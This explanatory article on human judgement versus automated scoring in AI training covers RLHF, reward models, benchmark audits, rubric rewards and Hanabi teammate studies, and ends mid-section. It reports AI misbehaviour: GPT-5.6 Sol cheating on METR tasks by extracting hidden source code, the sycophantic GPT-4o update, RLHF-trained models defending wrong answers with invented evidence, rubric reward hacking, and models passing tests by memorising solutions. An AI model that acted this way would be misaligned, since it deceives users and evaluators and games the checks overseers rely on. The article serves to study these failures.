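Verma nearly stopped a healthy training run because of unanimous groups. A 32-billion-parameter model was training on hard competition problems, and 70 per cent of its steps had zero reward and zero loss. He had already written the order to kill the run when it became clear that every answer in those groups was wrong, and that the model was learning steadily from groups with both right and wrong answers.

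### The same loop with a person in it

The judge in GRPO doesn't have to be a program. *DeepSeekMath* itself used a reward model, a network trained to predict the quality of an answer, to score 64 answers to each question. In principle, people could do the scoring in step 2.

In each round, DAPO samples 16 answers to each of 512 questions, or 8,192 answers in total. If people judged them in pairs, they would make 4,096 comparisons. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from real occupations, experts took over an hour on average to compare pieces of finished work. At that pace, one round would take about two years of full-time work. GDPval is an extreme case because its experts had whole documents to read, but even at a minute per comparison, a round would take 68 hours.

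Verma reports that in the usual training loop, writing the answers takes most of the time and checking them takes little. If people judged the answers, the judging would take most of the time. The designers also could not collect all the judgements in advance, because GRPO assumes that the answers come from the current model or one very close to it. By the time a panel had judged one model's answers, training should have moved on to a newer model's. This is one reason to train a reward model on a limited number of human comparisons and use it to score the answers.

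Even a limited number of human preference labels is expensive. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000 and says that much of the first batches gets thrown out while the buyer and supplier work out what they want. He contrasts this with an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase". A few lines of code can check whether an answer follows that instruction, so the label is free.

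Practice without people matters just as much in games. At one second per step, ACHA's 20 billion steps of Hanabi training would take more than 600 years with a human partner. AlphaZero could train by playing itself because the rules of chess determine who has won, but there is no such rule for whether Dana had a pleasant hour.

### Four hundred comparisons

Suppose a designer changes an assistant and wants to know whether people prefer the new version. If people would favour it in 55 per cent of comparisons, how many comparisons does the designer need to distinguish that from an even split?

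With n independent comparisons, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, which measures how far it typically strays from the truth by chance. A common rule asks for a gap of two standard errors. The gap here is 0.05, so:

2 × 0.5/√n = 0.05, which gives √n = 20 and n = 400

Even then, the designer has only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the preference, because the observed share will fall below 55 per cent half the time. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, the designer needs nearly 800 comparisons.

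The same kind of chance error affects pass rates on a test, but a program can check another 400 answers in a few minutes. At GDPval's pace, 400 comparisons would take ten weeks of full-time work.

It is also hard to collect independent human comparisons. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 people each judge the same 400 pairs of answers on two questions, which gave 80,000 judgements. The pairs covered three ways of generating answers, so each method had at most 134 pairs. That small number of pairs limits how precisely we can estimate a method's performance on new questions. Two standard errors come to almost 9 percentage points, and asking another 100 people about the same pairs would hardly reduce that.

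### How often people agree

In GDPval, experts agreed on which piece of work was better 71 per cent of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found almost the same rate, 71.4 per cent, when three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. All three chose the same report in 57.8 per cent of cases.

Two people choosing at random between two reports would agree half the time, so 71 per cent agreement is less impressive than it looks. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the judges' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (71.4 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.43. The experts agreed more on law, at 0.50, than on the arts, at 0.35.

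Kappa can also be misleading. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5 per cent of the time, yet kappa was 0, because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance.

*SocialArena* (2026) asked three annotators to choose one of four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39 per cent of items, far above the 6 per cent expected from random guessing, and the paper calls this a high level of consistency. But at least one annotator disagreed on the other 61 per cent, and a designer who wants a reward from those labels still has to decide how to handle the disagreements.

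People can agree almost perfectly when they judge work against specific criteria. In *MKA* (2026), human experts' pass-or-fail verdicts on whether professional work met such criteria matched 99.8 per cent of the time. How much judges disagree therefore depends heavily on the question. Anyone can check whether a report states last year's revenue, but judges asked which of two reports is better must each decide how much the revenue figure matters. A rubric, which is a written list of specific criteria, makes judgement more consistent by settling in advance what counts.

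### Mistakes and differences of taste

An agreement rate of 71 per cent doesn't tell us why people disagree. Perhaps everyone wants the same thing, but each judge slips and picks the wrong answer 17.6 per cent of the time. Two judges then agree when both are right or both slip:

0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71

Or perhaps nobody makes a mistake, and on each pair 82.4 per cent of people really prefer one answer and 17.6 per cent prefer the other. Two people picked at random then agree if they come from the same group, and the sum is the same.

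We can tell whether judges make mistakes or have settled tastes by asking them the same questions again. Judges who make mistakes will contradict themselves 29 per cent of the time, while judges with settled tastes will repeat their first answers.

Adding judges helps if they disagree because they make independent mistakes. A majority vote among three then picks the right answer 92 per cent of the time, and a larger panel does better still. But if their tastes differ, a larger panel only measures the split more precisely, and a policy trained on the majority's choice will still give 17.6 per cent of people the answer they like less.

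According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), the standard way of training on human comparisons implicitly treats all feedback as a noisy measurement of one true preference. The paper cites a growing body of work finding that disagreement often reflects real differences in values or interpretation. Its model learns to predict the spread of opinion instead of a single verdict.

Some disagreement comes from the material itself. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 language models and people sorted texts into categories. In the studies with more reliable human labels, agreement between models and people fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more with each other on texts that divided people, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were unclear.

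Why the experts disagree also affects how well a model could do. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71.4 per cent agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, and its own model reached 65.7 per cent. But if the experts disagree because of slips, that bound looks too low. A model that always found the shared preference would match a single expert about 82 per cent of the time, because only the expert would slip.

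Lambert says that preferences also drift during and after labelling, and depend on how someone frames the question. The answer to a maths problem stays the same, but a team that collects comparisons once and trains on them for months may be optimising preferences that people no longer hold.

### A clean number can be wrong

A program running a simple check gives the same result for the same answer every time, though even a perfectly repeatable check can be a bad one. Software tests are a little less dependable. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that hardware and setup may affect coding results, and its team had to fix several faults in the testing framework.

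Human choices affect what DAPO's reward checks. Its maths questions came with answers in many formats, which are hard to compare automatically, so the developers selected or rewrote questions to have whole-number answers. Where the answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c. For example, an answer of (1 + √5)/2 becomes 1 + 5 + 2 = 8. A model that wrongly works out (3 + √3)/2 also gets 8 and receives the full reward.

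DAPO's developers also chose a length limit. An answer loses more and more reward as it grows from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens (words or parts of words), so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. They acknowledge that length penalties can punish sound reasoning just for being long.

The best-documented faults are in coding benchmarks. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each problem by changing the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests fail before the repair and should pass after it, and others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

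OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 of those 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

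In one task, for example, the model had to make a program called pyreverse read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description. A model could solve the problem properly and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In another task, the tests covered three separate bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it had picked because a model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the full 500. OpenAI didn't audit the whole benchmark, so The Decoder was wrong to report the figure as a share of it.

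The audit also found errors in the models' favour. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that the parameter might have appeared in a later version of the software, so it had probably memorised the real fix during training. OpenAI found that models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of tasks or solutions from memory.

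The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest here, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better than they are. That is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's advice, though anyone can check the `get_annotation` example.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

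If both figures are right, at least a tenth of the tasks were broken and passed anyway, because 80% and 30% add up to 110%. A model can pass a broken task if the tests check too little to catch an incomplete repair, or if the model guesses or remembers a requirement that the description leaves out.

OpenAI had to go back to human judgement to find out whether the tests were right, and its reviewers disagreed. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks. A separate review, in which five engineers checked each task, counted 249. In 74 per cent of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the kinds of fault that the agent review had flagged.

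### Eleven hours or 270

Even when tests run as intended, people sometimes have to decide what counts as passing. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

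In June 2026 METR (2026) reported its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

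| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. The third figure is an extrapolation, since it lies far beyond the longest tasks in the set.

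The usual rule seems right for measuring whether the model can do the work, since cheating is no evidence that it can. But the rule may understate what the model could do without cheating, because it might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The first and last figures differ by a factor of more than 20, and a program could reproduce either one exactly from the same records once someone had chosen the rule.

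### Why the field keeps counting

Even a faulty benchmark is convenient for researchers, because it lets them compare their results with other people's. DAPO's developers could report 50 points on AIME 2024 and compare that with the 47 DeepSeek had published for the same base model. CAIS checked its testing setup by reproducing figures that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. A study of people is harder to reuse, because the next team will recruit different participants, who may have used better systems in the meantime.

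Companies also come to be expected to publish benchmark scores. OpenAI writes that SWE-bench Verified became a standard metric in announcements of new models, and a developer that left it out would have faced questions. Preferences can support a leaderboard too. Arena, which ranks models by asking people to compare their answers, reached annual revenue of about $100 million in 2026, according to Lambert. Arena needs a steady supply of people to make these comparisons.

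Most research groups don't have a large enough pool of human participants. The 29 participants in Siu and colleagues' Hanabi study spent about 58 hours in total and produced 174 scored games, far short of the recommended 1,000.

Hosea Siu, laughing, suggested another reason, a "staffing bias". He thinks most AI teams consist of people who want to do mathematics and optimisation, and few want to work on "squishy humans". He offered no figures, but the two Hanabi agents his laboratory used illustrate the point, since the researchers elsewhere who built them had judged them by their scores.

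## What happens when human approval becomes the reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model fitted to people's judgements. Developers used it to train ChatGPT and most of the chat assistants that followed.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually takes four steps:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text, and train it on examples of good answers so that it gives sensible replies.
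2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. People do this for many thousands of questions.
3. Developers train a reward model on these choices. It reads a question and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for the answers people chose than for the ones they rejected.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an update such as GRPO makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

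In the last step, developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

score = r(answer) − β × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here r is the reward model's number, π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer eight times as likely, the penalty is β × ln 8, or about 2.08β. Averaging ln(π/π₀) over the answers the model writes gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

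The penalty is there because the reward model learned only from human comparisons between answers that the starting model tends to write. If training pushes the language model towards very different answers, the reward model still scores them, but without any human comparisons of similar answers to base the scores on.

### A 70 per cent preference

To fit the reward model, developers need a formula that connects its numbers to people's choices. They generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

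P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If two answers have the same reward, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If people choose A 70 per cent of the time, we can solve for the gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

Training finds this gap by minimising a loss, the average of −ln P over the choices people made. A reward model that rates A and B equally has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. A gap of 0.85 lowers the loss to 0.61, and any other gap gives a higher loss.

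The formula determines only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as 100.85 and 100. This is harmless when each answer gets one reward, but it can make an agent fail at a task that takes a variable number of steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that loses a point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If we add 2 to every reward, the agent gains a point per step, and its best policy is never to reach the goal. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish the two reward functions, because the added points cancel.

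### What 0.85 leaves out

A click records which answer someone preferred, but not how strongly. The formula infers that strength from how often people choose one answer over the other. Suppose 99 per cent of people would slightly rather have a recipe in grams than in ounces. The reward gap is then ln 99 = 4.6, over five times the gap for a 70 per cent preference. Suppose instead that 70 out of 100 people mildly enjoy a joke in an answer about a funeral, while the other 30 find it hurtful. If the joke is worth +1 to each of the 70 and −10 to each of the 30, its average value is −2.3, but the reward model still scores the answer 0.85 higher with the joke than without it.

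The reward also leaves out why a person chose an answer. They may have chosen it because it is correct, because it is long and looks thorough, or because it agrees with them. The reward model learns whichever features of the text predict the choice, so if correct answers also tend to sound confident, a confident tone can raise the reward by itself.

A 70 per cent preference for one answer also doesn't show who disagreed. The same figure can result from judges with settled but different tastes or from judges who waver between answers. Knox and colleagues acknowledge making the "convenient-but-flawed assumption" that different people's preferences can simply be combined.

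Training can make the model almost never give B, even though 30 per cent of people wanted it. The policy that maximises the penalised score gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained model gives A 70 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, which makes the penalty weaker, it gives A 99.98 per cent of the time.

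### The car and the wall

When people compare clips of an agent's behaviour rather than two finished answers, designers must also assume what people are judging in each clip. Researchers usually assume that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum, or partial return.

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

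Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones. If nothing is left to chance, it is:

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

V is the total reward that the best possible play would collect from a given position onwards. Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1, so V(start) is −5. In one clip, the van drives two steps closer. The rewards add up to −2 and V(end) is −3, so the regret is 0. In the other clip, it drives two steps away. The rewards again add up to −2, but V(end) is −7, so the regret is 4. Partial return is the same for both clips, so it predicts a 50–50 split. With regret, the same σ formula predicts that 98 per cent of people will choose the first clip.

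Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better. They taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards in dollars, and then asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69 on such data, while partial return reached 0.62 and regret 0.57. When the researchers fitted rewards to small batches of the data, the regret formula also produced near-optimal driving more often than partial return. Both formulas did well with large batches.

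People therefore judge more than the clip shows them, at least in a game whose rules they know. Regret is harder to apply outside such a game, because someone has to estimate V for a reward that nobody has learned yet.

### Changing the question

Designers can try to get people to answer in the way the formula assumes, instead of changing the formula to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of influencing people's answers in the same delivery game.

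The researchers first showed people either the partial return or the regret for each clip, without telling them to use the number. About 40 people took part in each condition, and both displays moved their choices towards the formula based on the number shown. A real project couldn't display these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward that designers are trying to learn.

Next, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities. The training worked for both, with ten people per condition. But when people then judged clips from a new spaceship game, only the partial-return training still measurably affected their choices. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game had worn people out. The control group's choices were also already close to the regret formula, which left less room for improvement.

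The simplest method was to change the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" A second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and its choices shifted towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. A third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and its shift towards regret was too small to distinguish from chance. These groups had nine people each, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

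The same people with the same goal can give different comparisons when the question is worded differently, and a reward model will learn the difference as if it reflected what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating these comparisons as survey measurements. They expect the choice between partial return and regret to matter less for most current language-model training, where people judge a single answer, and more when people judge whole conversations.

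### Too much of a good score

Even a carefully fitted reward model is a proxy, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will exploit its errors. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Reward hacking is the more general term for raising the measured reward in a way that doesn't serve what the designer wanted.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people about every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

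The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is different from the earlier penalty strength). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 4.2 at d = 10, peaks at 5.0 around d = 20, drops to 3.1 at d = 40, and returns to zero at about d = 55. For the simpler method of writing many answers and keeping the one the proxy rates highest, the fitted formula is d × (α − βd), which also rises and falls.

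Larger proxies and more training comparisons raised the gold score the policy could reach. In these experiments, the drift penalty worked much like stopping training early, and didn't give a better gold score at the same distance from the start. The gold judge was also a model, so the exact curves may not carry over to people. A designer with a real human audience can't see the gold curve without going back and asking them.

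Researchers have since found this rise and fall repeatedly. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), found a similar decline in methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. In experiments on short fiction, Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion improved steadily over 200 steps, but the stories' overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

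### The GPT-4o update

In these experiments, a separate judge could show that the score had stopped tracking quality. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model with a fault that it had no such judge to detect.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

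One of the update's several changes was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for illustration, that an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward and 3 points lower on predicted thumbs-ups. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and predicted thumbs-ups a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. This modest change in the weights reverses which answer is rewarded more, although neither reward has changed.

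Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, looked good, but none of those that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results were good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

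This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from that of the other changes. But the A/B test wasn't an independent check on that reward, because it also counted thumbs-ups, along with users' preferences and how much they used the model. A model that had learned to get approval would therefore tend to pass.

In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who asks about quitting their job tomorrow and is told the plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up before seeing the consequences, just as the clip ends before the car hits the wall. OpenAI also conceded that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

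### Convincing, and wrong

People can also approve of an answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, or its solutions to programming problems. People accepted the model's work more often after RLHF, but it was no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming ones.

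The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance with selective or invented evidence, and its faulty programs were harder to check. Nobody had asked it to mislead, but the reward depended on whether an answer looked right to somebody in a hurry, and persuasion was one way to earn it. People with a whole afternoon for each answer would have caught more of the errors, but raters who work through thousands of comparisons don't have that much time.

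Advice about a quarrel may have no correct answer to check it against, and the person who suffers if it is bad may not be the one who rates it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did, even when a user described deception or something illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else.

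In the 2025 preprint of the paper, participants rated the sycophantic model higher for quality and trust than the other model, and said they were more likely to use it again. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view significantly less often, which may explain why participants became less willing to make up.

Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do after one conversation, not what they later did. But the ratings they collected are the sort of data that RLHF uses. Training on them would reward the model that left people less inclined to apologise, and the reward wouldn't account for the friend waiting for the apology, who gives no rating.

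### Written rules inside the reward

If approval is too vague, designers can reward a model for meeting a rubric instead. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing, where teachers split a judgement such as "good essay" into explicit criteria. In the finest-grained rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question.

Rubrics bring written rules back into reinforcement learning. A rubric's rules score the result, whereas the rule-based Hanabi agents used rules to choose their actions. Training has to find the behaviour that satisfies the rubric.

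*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate a reward from a rubric. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something the answer should avoid. A judge model decides whether each criterion holds. Ignoring minus signs, the reward is the sum of the weights for the good things the answer contains and the bad things it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

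Take an invented rubric for a question about a persistent cough:

- names three possible causes: +5
- says when to see a doctor: +3
- recommends antibiotics without an examination: −2

An answer that names the causes, leaves out the doctor and doesn't mention antibiotics earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. An answer that meets all three criteria earns 1. If it also falsely claims that coughs are contagious only at night, it still earns 1, because no criterion covers that claim.

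### A better judge with the same rubric

A policy can exploit this arrangement through the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two. They trained a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one for each subject. The weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92 per cent of both.

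Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had started to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. The reward kept climbing, but the panel's scores levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and 19 and 28 per cent in science.

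The judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted half of a two-part requirement as enough, gave credit for points the answer only implied, or mistook a related topic for the one in the rubric.

A stronger judge helped a lot, including on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

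Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the strongly judged medical model with the model before training. When the panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. Without the rubric, their ratings on a seven-point scale had changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
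|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

This probably happened because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9 per cent went to checking that statements were true or that something was absent. People can easily list what a good answer about coughs should include, but not every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. During training, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more wrong ones.

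These findings are correlations from one training run per setting, and the judges who preferred the original were language models, which may be biased about length. On individual criteria, the panel's agreement with human experts was in the range that other researchers report between people, but that doesn't show whether doctors would share its overall preference. But the same three models reversed their verdict when they judged without the rubric, and using a stronger judge can't fix that discrepancy.

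### Sending some criteria back to a program

One partial fix is to leave the judge as little as possible to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. When a criterion asks for something exact, such as a time or a position, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it. A judge model handles only the criteria that need interpretation.

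They also kept minor strengths from offsetting major faults by giving an answer zero reward if it fails any essential criterion. Across 15 benchmarks, their method beat ordinary training on verifiable rewards by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. That is a modest gain, on tasks that often have an exact answer. A program can't check whether a paragraph rambles by comparing it with a known answer.

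### Stories that people preferred

Creative writing has no exact answers, yet Motwani and colleagues report that people liked the results of their rubric training. They first showed that the usual approach, scoring each story against a fixed rubric, fails. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version did not consistently improve.

In the revised method, the judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares stories in pairs instead of scoring them separately, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If the model writes eight stories and they all improve, some still lose to others, so they can't all receive the maximum reward. The method also adds a criterion to the rubric every 100 training steps. The new criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. The aim is to shift weight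 to a new criterion before the model learns to exploit the current one.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair from the trained 4-billion-parameter model and the other from the original model. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.87 under the Bradley–Terry model. All three agreed on 70.8 per cent of the pairs. If each had chosen at random, with a 70.5 per cent chance of picking the trained model's story, all three would have agreed on only 38 per cent, so their agreement reflects real differences between the stories.

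This is better evidence than a panel of models, but it compares the method only with no training. We have to rely on a model judge for the contribution of each part. On one fiction benchmark, the fixed rubric with separate scores won 57.5 per cent of comparisons with the original model. Pairwise judging raised this to 69.6 per cent, and the growing rubric to 73.9 per cent. Most of the improvement over the usual approach came from asking which of two stories was better. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model lowered the win rate to 50.5 per cent, removing nearly all of the gain.

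Motwani and colleagues also report a 14.6 per cent improvement on HealthBench. I trust that less than the fiction result, because the researchers built their training criteria from the same rubrics that HealthBench uses to score answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that HealthBench, too, gives most of its weight to what an answer contains. A model could therefore score higher and still write answers that a reader would like less.

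Rubrics give designers a usable score for the part of a preference that somebody can list in advance. Dana could write "waits until I have finished speaking" for her furniture robot, and a judge could check a recording for it. She would have more trouble with "doesn't get on my nerves", and if she left it out, a robot that met every other criterion might still annoy her constantly. To find out, someone would have to ask her about the session as a whole. That is practical for a test at the end of training, since the three annotators made 1,500 comparisons between them, but DAPO would need 4,096 for a single round of training.

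## Do people prefer the teammate that scores best?

People generally like to win, so a designer might expect them to prefer the partner that helps them score most. When Ross Allen and his colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory planned their Hanabi experiment, they expected people to score higher with a learned agent than with a rule-based one, and to like the learned agent more as a result.

### Two partners, six games

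Siu and colleagues compared SmartBot with Other-Play, the best learned agent available to them. Its training is meant to keep it from relying on signals that only its copies understand. Other-Play had averaged 22.5 points with AI partners it had not trained with, and 15.8 with people in a small earlier test. The researchers found no earlier test of SmartBot with people.

Each of the 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied which agent came first and did not tell participants which one they were playing with. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50, which gave players some reason to care about points.

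After each game, participants rated twelve statements, such as "The agent and I have good teamwork" and "I do not trust the agent", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After all six games, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

The scores did not differ significantly, but people favoured SmartBot in seven of the eight comparisons. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more and found it more reliable. They understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was the better Hanabi player and had a better grasp of the game. These differences remained significant after a correction for the number of questions asked.

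The exception was mental workload, on which participants were split. Their comments suggest that they often found Other-Play easy to play with because they had given up on it. After it ignored several hints, one participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is".

The paper reports a strong preference for SmartBot across the group of 29 participants, which could include a few people who disagreed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's press article says that all 29 clearly preferred SmartBot, which the paper doesn't claim.

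### How big a difference could 29 people miss?

The test on the scores gave p = 0.709. If the two agents were equally good partners, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one in about 71 per cent of such experiments. This result gives no reason to think that either agent scored better, but it doesn't show that they are equal, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

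We can roughly estimate how large that difference could be. For ten of the 29 participants, the three-game totals with the two agents differed by at least 17 points. If the differences for all 29 follow a bell curve centred near zero, their standard deviation is about 18 points, and their average has a standard error of 18/√29 = 3.3 points. Two standard errors come to 6.7 points over three games, or about 2.2 points per game.

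This ignores some things that the researchers' analysis allowed for, such as people scoring higher in their second set of games. Even so, one agent could have added a point or two per game without the experiment detecting it. The best published learned agent beats SmartBot by only 1.6 points when each plays with copies of itself, so the experiment could have missed a difference of the size that researchers usually report as progress.

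The preference for SmartBot, by contrast, was large enough to show up in the same small sample.

### The experts and the high scorers

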